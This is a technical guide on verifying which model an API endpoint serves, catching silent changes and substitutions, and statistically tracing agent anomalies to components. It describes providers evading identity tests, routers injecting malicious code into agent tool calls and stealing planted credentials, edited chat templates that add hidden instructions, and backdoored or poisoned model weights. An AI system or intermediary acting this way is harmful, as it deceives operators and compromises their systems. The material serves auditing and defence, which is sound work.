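All three methods can also miss a change that affects only some of the traffic, like the 2025 serving faults that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If one request in six goes to altered machines, an average over all requests moves only about a sixth as much as it would if every request did. The methods also cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model when monitoring began, because the baseline they compare against already includes it.

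None of the methods can identify what changed, because new weights, a new system prompt and a new type of processor can all shift the same measurement. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change affects the agent's work, so the operator still has to compare results on some of the agent's own tasks from before and after the alarm, if records or stored tests make that possible. Detecting a change is also different from testing whether the endpoint serves the model it names, since an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start will look stable.

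A provider could also recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x", with a one-token limit, does not resemble normal traffic. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test of this kind works against a provider that knows the prompts and has tuned its system to them. They suggest spreading requests over several accounts, locations and usage patterns. This is worth the effort for an auditor who suspects deception, but most operators are trying to catch routine changes, which a provider has little reason to hide so carefully.

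Operators should check the provider's terms before they start monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products. Monitoring a supplier is not building a competing product, but Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

### Turning a change date into a version label

A detected change is useful for attribution only if the operator can connect it to particular runs. The operator can do this by treating each stable period of an endpoint as a version and labelling it, just as a package has a version number. Run records can then be grouped by label even though the model name never changed.

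1. Monitor each endpoint separately, through the same route, region and account type that the agent uses. If the agent goes through a gateway, direct the test requests to one named provider, because a switch between providers would otherwise look like a change in the model.
2. When an alarm occurs, send a fresh set of test requests to see whether the change persists. If every endpoint seems to have changed at the same moment, check the monitoring software first.
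3. Find the last test that matches the old behaviour and the first that matches the new. The change happened somewhere between them.
4. Close the old label at the earlier time and open a new one at the later time. Do the same when the provider announces a change or the returned model name changes.
5. Compare the time of every model call in the run records with these periods and attach the matching label. Calls that fall in the gap get the label "uncertain".

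An alarm often comes later than the change it detects. Stability Monitor needed 18 hourly fingerprints to detect the lower temperature, so an operator who started the new version label at the alarm would have mislabelled most of a day's runs. To avoid this, the operator can keep the old test results and, after an alarm, compare each of them with both the old baseline and the new one. Log probability tracking with 24-hour windows has a similar but smaller problem, and the individual hourly responses usually show more exactly when the shift happened.

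Suppose the operator of the invoice agent tests `model-x` at `provider-b` every four hours. The test at 22:00 on 17 November matches the old behaviour and the test at 02:00 on 18 November does not. This program assigns the labels:

```python
periods = [
    ("v1", "2026-10-01T00:00:00Z", "2026-11-17T22:00:00Z"),
    ("v2", "2026-11-18T02:00:00Z", "2026-11-20T06:00:00Z"),
]

def label(call_time):
    for name, first, last in periods:
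        if first <= call_time <= last:
            return name
    return "uncertain"

print(label("2026-11-18T09:12:44Z"))  # v2
print(label("2026-11-17T23:30:00Z"))  # uncertain
```

The first time is the start of the example run, `run-2041`, and a model call at that moment belongs to v2. The latest period ends at the most recent matching test, so its end moves forward with each new one. The version for a call made after that test is uncertain until the next test. A long run can contain calls from both versions, in which case the operator should record both labels.

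The labels belong in a separate table, and the original run records should stay as they are. A label is an inference from test results, and the operator may revise it after running the tests again with another threshold. Changing the records would also change their stack fingerprints and break any signatures. When looking for patterns, the operator can group runs by both endpoint and label, so that v2 at one provider isn't confused with v2 at another.

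If a provider rolls back an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the period after the rollback may match an older baseline. It should still get its own label, with a note of the match, because similar answers to a few test prompts do not prove that the whole system is the same.

A false alarm does less harm than a missed change. It splits one version into two smaller groups, but the operator can merge them later. A missed change puts two different systems under one label, and the older runs then make a fault in the newer system look weaker than it is. An operator labelling runs can therefore reasonably accept more false alarms than the field studies did. This doesn't work for an endpoint like DeepInfra's in November 2025, where a new label every few hours would leave hardly any runs in each group. The operator can record such an endpoint as unstable and compare it as a whole with other providers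 of the same model.

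## Testing whether the model served is the model named

Change detection compares an endpoint only with its own past behaviour, so it can't reveal that the endpoint has served the wrong model since the first request. To test the model's identity, an operator needs an outside reference, such as the developer's official service or a copy of the model on the operator's own hardware.

The claim can also be false for only a fraction of requests. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the named model, an average over all the answers shows only about a tenth of the difference between the two models.

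### Gateways, aggregators and resellers

Many agents reach their model through intermediaries. Besides gateways, these include aggregators, which pool accounts or access keys, and resellers, which sell access they bought. Intermediaries can also buy from each other. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets it from an aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. The developer's software contains only the reseller's address, so the developer can't see the rest of the route.

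Encryption protects data on each connection along the route, but not within the intermediaries. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an intermediary holds the prompt, the response and every tool input and output as readable text while it handles a request. The intermediary can therefore copy a password, substitute another model or change the answer.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. Customers use them to save money or because the developer doesn't serve their country. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that sends fixed questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched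 a model other than the one advertised.

Four of the 11 endpoints matched a small open-weight model from another developer, but two matched a larger model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, so not all of the 11 looked like attempts to save money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a far weaker model, which is hard to believe because they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. LLMmap reports the nearest model in its library, which can be wrong if the true model runs with unusual settings. In a check on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. Most of the 11 endpoints probably did differ from the official service, but what they were running is less certain.

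An endpoint can also match the named model and still perform much worse than the official service. All three services' endpoints for Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, asked ten commercial gateways 55 questions, five times each. Their classifier identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. At one gateway it was 48%, which would fit sending about half the requests to another model, but shortened prompts or answers might have the same effect. The study covers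 a single period and does not establish the causes.

Some intermediaries also change what the agent does. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free intermediaries, which they call routers. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two of the nine altered tool calls only under certain conditions, so a short test might have missed the changes. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the results are weak evidence about large corporate gateways.

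According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, an agent cannot verify that the tool call it receives is the one the model produced. If a router altered the call, the operator's log would show the altered command as part of the model's response, even though the model might be the one named. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that for a coding agent, the response can include file edits and dependency changes, so a router that alters it can alter the project. An identity test would not detect this, because it examines ordinary answers, which the router can leave unchanged.

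### How Cai and colleagues framed the problem

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting model substitution as a statistical problem. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the claimed model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *A*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the endpoint does. If the provider is honest, *A* = *P* for every prompt the user might send, and if the provider has substituted another model, *A* and *P* differ for at least some prompts. The auditor sees only samples from *A* and must decide which hypothesis is true with few false alarms, few missed substitutions and a reasonable number of requests.

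The provider may also try to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues considered four ways to do this:

- The provider serves a quantised copy, whose answers differ only slightly from the original's.
- It mixes models at random, so that *A* = *pP* + (1 − *p*)*R*, where *R* is the substitute's distribution and *p* is the share of honest answers.
- It recognises test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.
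- It withholds information such as log probabilities.

Simple tests fail against some of these. Asking the model its name doesn't work, because a provider can add a system prompt telling it to give a different name. Even without such a prompt, the models in the study named their family and developer but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. In earlier work, a classifier trained on writing style distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to distinguish models from their quantised copies, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

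Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, compares whole distributions of responses. The auditor collects several responses to each prompt from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. The test counts how often two responses have the same token in the same position. If responses from the same source agree more often than responses from different sources, the distributions differ, and a permutation test shows whether the gap could be due to chance. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing usually failed to detect quantised copies of smaller models.

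The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one response from the endpoint for each prompt, so the auditor can use ordinary questions that the provider is less likely to recognise as a test. For each prompt, the auditor generates a set of responses with a local copy of the model, scores every response, including the endpoint's, by how likely the local model is to produce it, and records the rank of the endpoint's response. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks across many prompts suggest that the endpoint runs another model.

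### Finding a small fraction of substituted answers

Neither method works well when a substitute answers only a few requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test for this case that needs only the model's text output. IRIS prompts the model for random digits, numbers or short strings. Models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases, which IRIS learns from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes. The test also works for closed models if the auditor can use the developer's official service as the reference.

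IRIS looks for tells, which are responses that the claimed model would rarely give. Suppose a substitute answers a fraction *ε* of requests and a share *q* of its responses are tells. The chance of seeing at least one tell in *m* requests is

1 − (1 − *εq*)^*m*

If the substitute answers 10% of requests and half of its responses reveal the substitution, an auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing such a response. If the substitute answers only 5% of requests, the auditor needs 119. The number of requests needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*, where *ε* is the share of requests the substitute answers.

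This calculation assumes that the genuine model almost never produces a tell. If it sometimes does, the auditor has to detect a small rise in the frequency of tells. In the worst case, the number of requests needed grows with 1/*ε*², so halving *ε* quadruples it. The auditor can also use the frequency of tells to estimate *ε*, the fraction of responses that come from the substitute. Suppose 2% of the claimed model's responses are tells, compared with 52% of the substitute's. If 12% of the endpoint's responses are tells, the estimated fraction is (12 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 20%.

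Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried IRIS on mixtures of real responses from 17 commercial models, covering 272 combinations of claimed model and substitute. In 218 of these, the two models were different enough for the test to work. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, its average power in those cases was 0.85 and its false-alarm rate was 0.017. The other 54 combinations included many pairs of closely related models, such as two from the Qwen3 family. A provider looking for a cheap and inconspicuous substitute might well choose a closely related model.

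The IRIS paper also compared providers that served the same open-weight model and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. It attributes this to quantisation and inference software, so a difference from the reference does not mean that a provider has swapped the model. Honest providers also choose different sampling settings and add their own system prompts. A test has to tolerate some differences to avoid flagging many honest providers, but if it tolerates too much, it will miss a provider that uses a substitute model for one request in ten.

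### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest variation from substitution by how each affects a batch of responses. A higher temperature makes all the responses somewhat more surprising. A substitute model that answers one request in ten makes a few responses very surprising and leaves the others unchanged. API-TAIL first removes the shift shared by all responses, then counts the responses that still stand out.

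The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, keeps one response to each, and runs a local copy of the claimed model over the responses. The surprisal of each token is its log probability under the local model with the sign reversed, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Genuine responses contain unlikely tokens too, so API-TAIL measures excess surprisal, which is the difference from the average that the model itself would produce. It then divides the total by its standard deviation:

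*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprisal if the claimed model had chosen that token, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. A response with a *z* of 0 is as surprising as a typical response from the claimed model.

Suppose a response has 30 tokens, and at every position the claimed model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 0.43. A genuine response contains three of the unlikely tokens on average, and a response with exactly three has a *z* of 0. A response with eight has an excess surprisal of 10.99. Dividing by √(30 × 0.43), or about 3.61, gives a *z* of 3.04.

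The probabilities depend on the temperature, which the auditor may not know, since a provider can ignore the requested setting. API-TAIL computes the scores at 151 temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the batch's *z* scores sum to nearly zero. This also corrects for part of the shift caused by other settings, such as penalties for repeating words. Maximum likelihood, the more familiar way to fit a temperature, gives more weight to responses with high variance. When Mei and colleagues used it instead, the test's power on one set of long responses fell from 0.69 to 0.06.

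API-TAIL then counts the responses with a *z* above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one genuine response in 740 would exceed 3. Legitimate configurations produce more than that, so the auditor has to work out how many to allow. The auditor generates responses with the claimed model under 16 to 19 such configurations, which vary the temperature, penalties, system prompt and numerical precision. For each configuration, the auditor simulates many tests and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold, and an endpoint fails if its count is higher. In the study, the threshold was between 5 and 8 out of 200 responses.

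The choice of configurations determines what counts as the same model. Cai and colleagues treat a quantised copy as a substitute, but API-TAIL's configurations include some quantised versions, so its threshold allows for them. A customer who has paid for full precision would need a list that excludes them.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. They judged honesty from the providers' descriptions and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not rule out secret substitution. To measure power, they mixed real responses from other models with responses they generated locally with the claimed model. The table shows the power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests. Short responses had at most 30 tokens. Long responses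 had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
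| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. API-TAIL detected nothing in long responses from that model on its developer's platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests, the power was only 0.07. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect, so the settings on the developer's platform may have made its text more probable under the claimed model. API-TAIL counts only responses that are less probable than expected, so it can miss a substitute whose settings make its text more predictable.

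Model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitution on short responses when their thresholds were set over the same configurations. This shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when its threshold has to tolerate honest variation, but not how well the two methods work in the conditions they were designed for, because Mei and colleagues had to adapt both for this comparison.

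One test cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes on a single graphics processor. But the auditor needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out testing GPT-5, Claude and other closed models. A failed test also doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of the tests with short responses and 99% with long ones.

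A determined provider can try to make a substitute model imitate the genuine one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to deceive fingerprint tests, so they treat a pass as no evidence of substitution rather than proof that the model is authentic.

### Recognising a model from an agent's actions

An agent's operator often has thousands of recorded tool calls but few plain answers to test questions. Several research groups have tried to identify the model from such records. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) distinguishes active methods, where the tester chooses the model's input, from passive ones, where the tester only observes. An operator can use either kind, but a website that the agent visits can usually only observe.

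In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of browser agents running on 14 models. Each agent answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, and a classifier tried to identify its model from the recordings. The headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for the best-recognised model on one of four sets of tasks. The average across models and tasks was about 75%, and the lowest score was 45%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The timing of the actions was the most informative clue. Average recognition rose from 27% after 10 recorded events to 72% after 100.

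These scores apply only when the harness stays the same. A classifier trained on agents in one harness did little better than chance on the same models in another. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. The prompt mattered too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues prescribed a fixed procedure for a shopping task, the score of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 0.917 to 0.443. After retraining on the new prompts, it reached 0.955, which shows that the models still behaved differently from each other.

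*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) reports a similar limit for coding agents. Its active method, LIDAR, gives the agent small programming tasks and records whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a specification and a test disagree. LIDAR was tested on 24 models in three harnesses, with a separate set of references for each harness. It identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time when it had a reference for that model. When the tests included unfamiliar models from the same families, its balanced accuracy was about 80%.

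*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in identifying a conversational agent's underlying model from its conversations. The method also distinguished between two system prompts with 91% accuracy, though this fell below 80% when one prompt was a paraphrase of the other. An investigator who detects a change in an agent's conversations therefore has to determine whether it comes from the model or the system prompt.

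Unlike an outside observer, an operator can see from the run records which harness and prompt each agent used. The operator can record reference runs through the developer's official service and compare later runs with them, but needs new ones after every harness update. Timing is a poor guide to which model is running, because a busy server or a longer network route can also change it. An unusual pattern of actions is a reason to test the model's identity directly, if the endpoint allows it.

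### What a cooperative provider can prove

Attested hardware lets a provider give stronger evidence of which model it runs than any outside test can. The processor runs software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It hashes the software at startup and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected software. This identifies the model only if the hash also covers the model's weights, or if the software can load only the expected weights.

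The customer still has to trust the manufacturer, the hardware's resistance to physical attack, and whoever reviewed the inference software. Cai and colleagues expect attested hardware to slow a model down less than zero-knowledge proofs. These can prove that a computation used particular weights without revealing the weights, but they are very slow for large models. Attestation works only if the provider agrees to use particular processors. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes attested hardware for routers as well, which would let customers check the software that handles their readable traffic.

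Verifiable inference can work on ordinary hardware. With TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues published in 2025, the provider sends a short digest of the model's intermediate calculations along with its answer. A checker with the same weights runs the model over the finished text and compares the results. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar digests for similar values, because machines round numbers differently and an ordinary hash would fail. Processing the whole text at once is faster than generating it token by token, but the checker still needs suitable hardware. If the developer keeps its weights secret, customers have to rely on an auditor who has access to them. Checking a random sample of answers takes less computation, but the provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will check.

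These methods identify the model that produced an answer, but an intermediary can still change the answer before it reaches the agent. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their responses, including the model's name and the arguments of each tool call, so that the agent can check them before it acts. Crosley reports that they knew of no major provider that did this. A signature would expose a router that rewrote a command, but it would not stop a router from copying passwords. It would also prove only that the provider stated the model's name, so it would not replace attestation.

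### Operators who run their own weights

Operators who download a model and run it themselves do not have to trust a provider's statement about which model answered. They can hash the files and compare the digests with those that the developer published. This program prints a digest for every file in a model's folder (`file_digest` requires Python 3.11 or later):

```python
import hashlib, pathlib

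root = pathlib.Path("model-x")
for path in sorted(root.rglob("*")):
    if path.is_file():
        with path.open("rb") as f:
            digest = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
        print(digest, path.relative_to(root))
```

A model's smaller files matter as well as its weights. The tokenizer divides text into tokens, and the chat template combines the system prompt with the user's messages. An attacker who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

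As with package checksums, published digests prove nothing if an attacker can replace them along with the model. Model signing addresses this much as signing does for software builds. The developer signs a list of the digests of all the files, and the operator checks the signature with a public key from another source. The operator must also check that the server loaded those files, because inference software can add a fine-tuned adapter or quantise the weights as it loads them. The run record should include these settings and the adapter's digest.

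A correct digest and a valid signature show that the operator has the file the developer released, but not what the model learned in training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that fine-tuned models on public hubs can contain backdoors. Someone may have planted a backdoor, or the developer may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Large training sets may offer less protection against poisoning than their size suggests. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which *Malice in Agentland* (2025) cites in its study of backdoors in the AI supply chain, finds that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training sets grow. If this holds, more data does not make poisoning much harder, as it would if an attacker had to control a fixed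 share of the data. The poisoned share can also become so small that a developer who inspects a random sample of the data is unlikely to find it.

Identity tests can't reveal such a backdoor either, because the official weights they use as a reference already contain it. If someone discovers the backdoor another way, the operator can search the run records for the digest and find every agent that used those weights.

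## Finding the component on which anomalies cluster

Searching run records for a bad digest works only after somebody has identified the bad component. More often, an operator notices that some runs went wrong and has hundreds of possible causes to consider. If one component is responsible, runs that used it should go wrong more often than runs that didn't. The operator can look for such a component by counting:

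1. Decide what counts as an anomaly.
2. Apply that criterion to every run, including those nobody complained about.
3. Compute the anomaly rate for each component, which is the share of its runs that were anomalous.
4. Compare that rate with the rate in runs that lacked the component.
5. Correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Repeat the comparison within groups of runs that have other components in common.

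This produces a short list of suspects, which the operator then has to test by experiment.

### Choosing a criterion and counting every run

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly as anything before, during or after a run that interrupts the task or prevents the agent from completing it effectively. This is too vague for counting, because two reviewers may disagree about what "effectively" means. It also leaves out cases like postmark-mcp, a package that copied every email to a stranger while the agents using it sent the emails as asked. A better criterion is one that a program can check in every run, such as "the agent sent an email to an address that does not appear in the task". The operator should choose the criterion before looking at the components, because otherwise it is easy to adjust it, even unintentionally, until some component stands out.

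Some anomalies require judgement because the same request can have several acceptable answers, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. Reviewers will make mistakes, but if they miss half the anomalies regardless of the component, the measured rates for two components both halve and their ratio stays the same. False alarms do more harm because they shrink the ratio. If the true rates are 0.5% and 2%, and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of normal runs, the measured rates are about 1.5% and 3%, so a fourfold difference looks twofold. Reviewers shouldn't know which components a run used.

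Counting only the bad runs can point to the wrong component. *Debugging Crashes using Continuous Contrast Set Mining* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of Facebook app crashes in which build 38 was the most common version. Build 38 was about as common in other groups of crashes, perhaps because more people used it than any other build. Build 44 accounted for fewer of the crashes, but its share was 150% higher than expected. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by blocking build 44.

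Crash-reporting systems receive data mostly from programs that failed, so they often have to compare one group of failures with other failures. An operator who keeps a record of every run can compute the anomaly rate for each component. Long runs have more opportunities to go wrong, so if run lengths differ a lot between components, counting anomalies per model call is fairer than counting them per run. Runs that used two versions of a component belong in a separate category.

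### The rate ratio and Fisher's exact test

Suppose an operator has 10,000 run records, half from agents with version 1.4 of an SDK and half from agents with version 1.5.

| SDK version | Anomalies | Runs | Anomaly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 40 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |

The rate ratio is the anomaly rate with a component divided by the rate without it:

rate ratio = (*a*/*n*₁) / (*b*/*n*₀)

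Here *a* is the number of anomalies in the *n*₁ runs that used the component, and *b* is the number in the *n*₀ runs that did not. For SDK 1.5 the ratio is 1.4/0.8, or 1.75.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. If the SDK makes no difference, the 110 anomalies are scattered at random over the 10,000 runs. The probability that exactly *a* of them fall among the runs with SDK 1.5 is

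C(*n*₁, *a*) × C(*n*₀, *b*) / C(*n*₁ + *n*₀, *a* + *b*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The p-value is the total probability of all splits that are no more likely than the real one. In Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact

# Rows: with SDK 1.5, without it. Columns: anomalous, normal.
ratio, p = fisher_exact([[70, 4930], [40, 4960]])
print(p)
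```

The program prints a p-value of about 0.005. The value it stores as `ratio` is the odds ratio, which is close to the rate ratio when anomalies are rare. A chi-square test gives a similar answer here, but it is unreliable when any cell has an expected count below about 5, which happens often with rare anomalies and little-used packages.

The operator should also compute a confidence interval for the ratio. For rare anomalies, an approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where *k* = e^(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)). For SDK 1.5, the interval is about 1.2 to 2.6. So far, the evidence against the new SDK looks fairly strong.

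### When another component explains the difference

The 10,000 runs also used two models, A and B. Splitting the same counts by model gives a different picture.

| | SDK 1.4 | SDK 1.5 | Both SDK versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 in 4,000 (0.5%) | 10 in 2,000 (0.5%) | 30 in 6,000 (0.5%) |
| Model B | 20 in 1,000 (2%) | 60 in 3,000 (2%) | 80 in 4,000 (2%) |
| Both models | 40 in 5,000 (0.8%) | 70 in 5,000 (1.4%) | 110 in 10,000 (1.1%) |

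Each model has the same anomaly rate with either SDK, and model B's rate is four times model A's. SDK 1.5 looked worse because 60% of its runs used model B, compared with 20% of SDK 1.4's runs. This is called confounding, where a second factor affects the outcome and is more common alongside one of the things being compared.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a tool that looks for features unusually common in a group of crashes. *Automatically Analyzing Groups of Crashes for Finding Correlations* (Castelluccio, Sansone and colleagues, 2017) describes a group in which 83.9% of crash reports listed a Windows file called bcryptPrimitives.dll, compared with 33.91% of all reports. Among computers running Windows 10, the figures were 100% and 98.44%. Nearly every Windows 10 computer that crashed had loaded the file, so it was not a useful clue. The tool now contains a map of dependencies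 like the one between this file and Windows 10, and makes the comparison within the relevant subset of crashes.

With many groups, the operator can combine the comparisons into one adjusted ratio. The Mantel–Haenszel method does this with the formula

adjusted ratio = Σ(*a* × *n*₀/*N*) / Σ(*b* × *n*₁/*N*)

where *N* is the number of runs in each group and the sums are over all groups. In the example, model A contributes 10 × 4,000/6,000 = 6.67 to the top and 20 × 2,000/6,000 = 6.67 to the bottom. Model B contributes 15 to each, so the adjusted ratio is exactly 1.

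SDK 1.5 could still be raising the anomaly rate by as much as half, because with so few anomalies the 95% interval for the adjusted ratio runs from about 0.66 to 1.5. The operator can adjust only for things that somebody recorded. If model B handled most of the difficult invoices and nobody recorded the type of task, the operator may attribute anomalies to model B that the invoices caused.

### A fault that needs two components

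Now suppose that model B with SDK 1.4 had 5 anomalies in its 1,000 runs instead of 20, and that the other three cells stayed the same.

| | SDK 1.4 | SDK 1.5 | Both SDK versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 in 4,000 (0.5%) | 10 in 2,000 (0.5%) | 30 in 6,000 (0.5%) |
| Model B | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 60 in 3,000 (2%) | 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) |
| Both models | 25 in 5,000 (0.5%) | 70 in 5,000 (1.4%) | 95 in 10,000 (0.95%) |

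The anomaly rate is raised only when model B runs with SDK 1.5. The other three pairings of model and SDK all have the same, lower rate. Statisticians call this an interaction. The totals make each component look faulty on its own, because SDK 1.5 has 2.8 times the anomaly rate of SDK 1.4 and model B has 3.25 times the rate of model A. The interaction could happen if model B writes some tool calls in a form that SDK 1.5 parses incorrectly, in which case neither vendor would see the fault when testing with the other's older product.

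The adjusted ratio would be misleading here, because it averages a ratio of 1 for model A and a ratio of 4 for model B into a number that describes neither model. The operator should look at the separate ratios before combining them. The operator should also check that the one cell in which the two examples differ is reliable, because the difference is only 15 anomalies. Within model B, Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between 5 in 1,000 and 60 in 3,000. The evidence that the SDK makes no difference with model A is weaker, because that comparison includes only 30 anomalies.

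### Hundreds of packages, dozens of false leads

Two models and two SDK versions give only a few comparisons, but an agent may have 800 packages. If all of them are harmless and the operator tests each at the usual threshold of 0.05, about 800 × 0.05 = 40 will look suspicious by chance. (Fisher's test gives somewhat fewer, because it is cautious when counts are small.)

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 800 packages, this gives 0.05/800 = 0.0000625. The chance of even one false lead is then at most 5%, even if some of the packages usually occur together. However, it takes more evidence to identify a package that really does cause anomalies. Suppose half of all runs used a certain package and every anomaly occurred in those runs. Six anomalies would be enough for a p-value below 0.05, but it would take 15 to get below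 0.0000625.

Combinations are much harder to test than single components, because 800 packages form 319,600 possible pairs. The method behind Mozilla's tool allows for this by giving half of the permitted error to single features, a quarter to pairs, an eighth to triples and so on. If it tested every package and every pair, the thresholds would be about 0.00003 for a package and 0.00000004 for a pair. Most operators will therefore do better to test single components first and then only the combinations that include a suspect component.

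False discovery control is a less strict alternative that allows some false leads but limits their expected share of all leads. The usual version is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator chooses an acceptable share *q*, sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times *q*/*m*. Every component up to and including that one is a lead.

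With 800 packages and *q* = 0.1, the limit is 0.000125 for the smallest p-value and rises by the same amount for each one after it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00009, 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. The first four are within their limits and the fifth is not, so the operator has four leads. Bonferroni would have kept only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related tests, and a stricter version covers other cases. If the operator can easily test each lead, a list with a few false entries is usually better than one that omits the package at fault. Bonferroni's threshold is more appropriate when deciding whether to accuse a vendor in public.

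Neither correction protects against confounding. SDK 1.5's p-value of 0.005 in the first example would not pass Bonferroni's threshold for 800 comparisons. With ten times as many runs at the same rates, the p-value would pass easily, although the SDK would still make no difference within either model.

### Packages that change together

Suppose a developer updates both `http-client` and `json-tools` in one lockfile change. Every run before the update has both old versions, and every run after it has both new ones. The two packages therefore have identical counts, rate ratios and p-values, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish their effects. The operator needs runs in which only one of the packages changed, which might come from another project or from an experiment.

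The practical solution is to treat packages with the same pattern of use as one candidate and list all their names. This also reduces the number of comparisons. If an agent has had ten successive lockfiles and each package changed at most once, there are only nine patterns, one for each update, however many packages there are. The Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.0000625 to about 0.0056. A package that was the same in every run can't be compared, because there are no runs without it.

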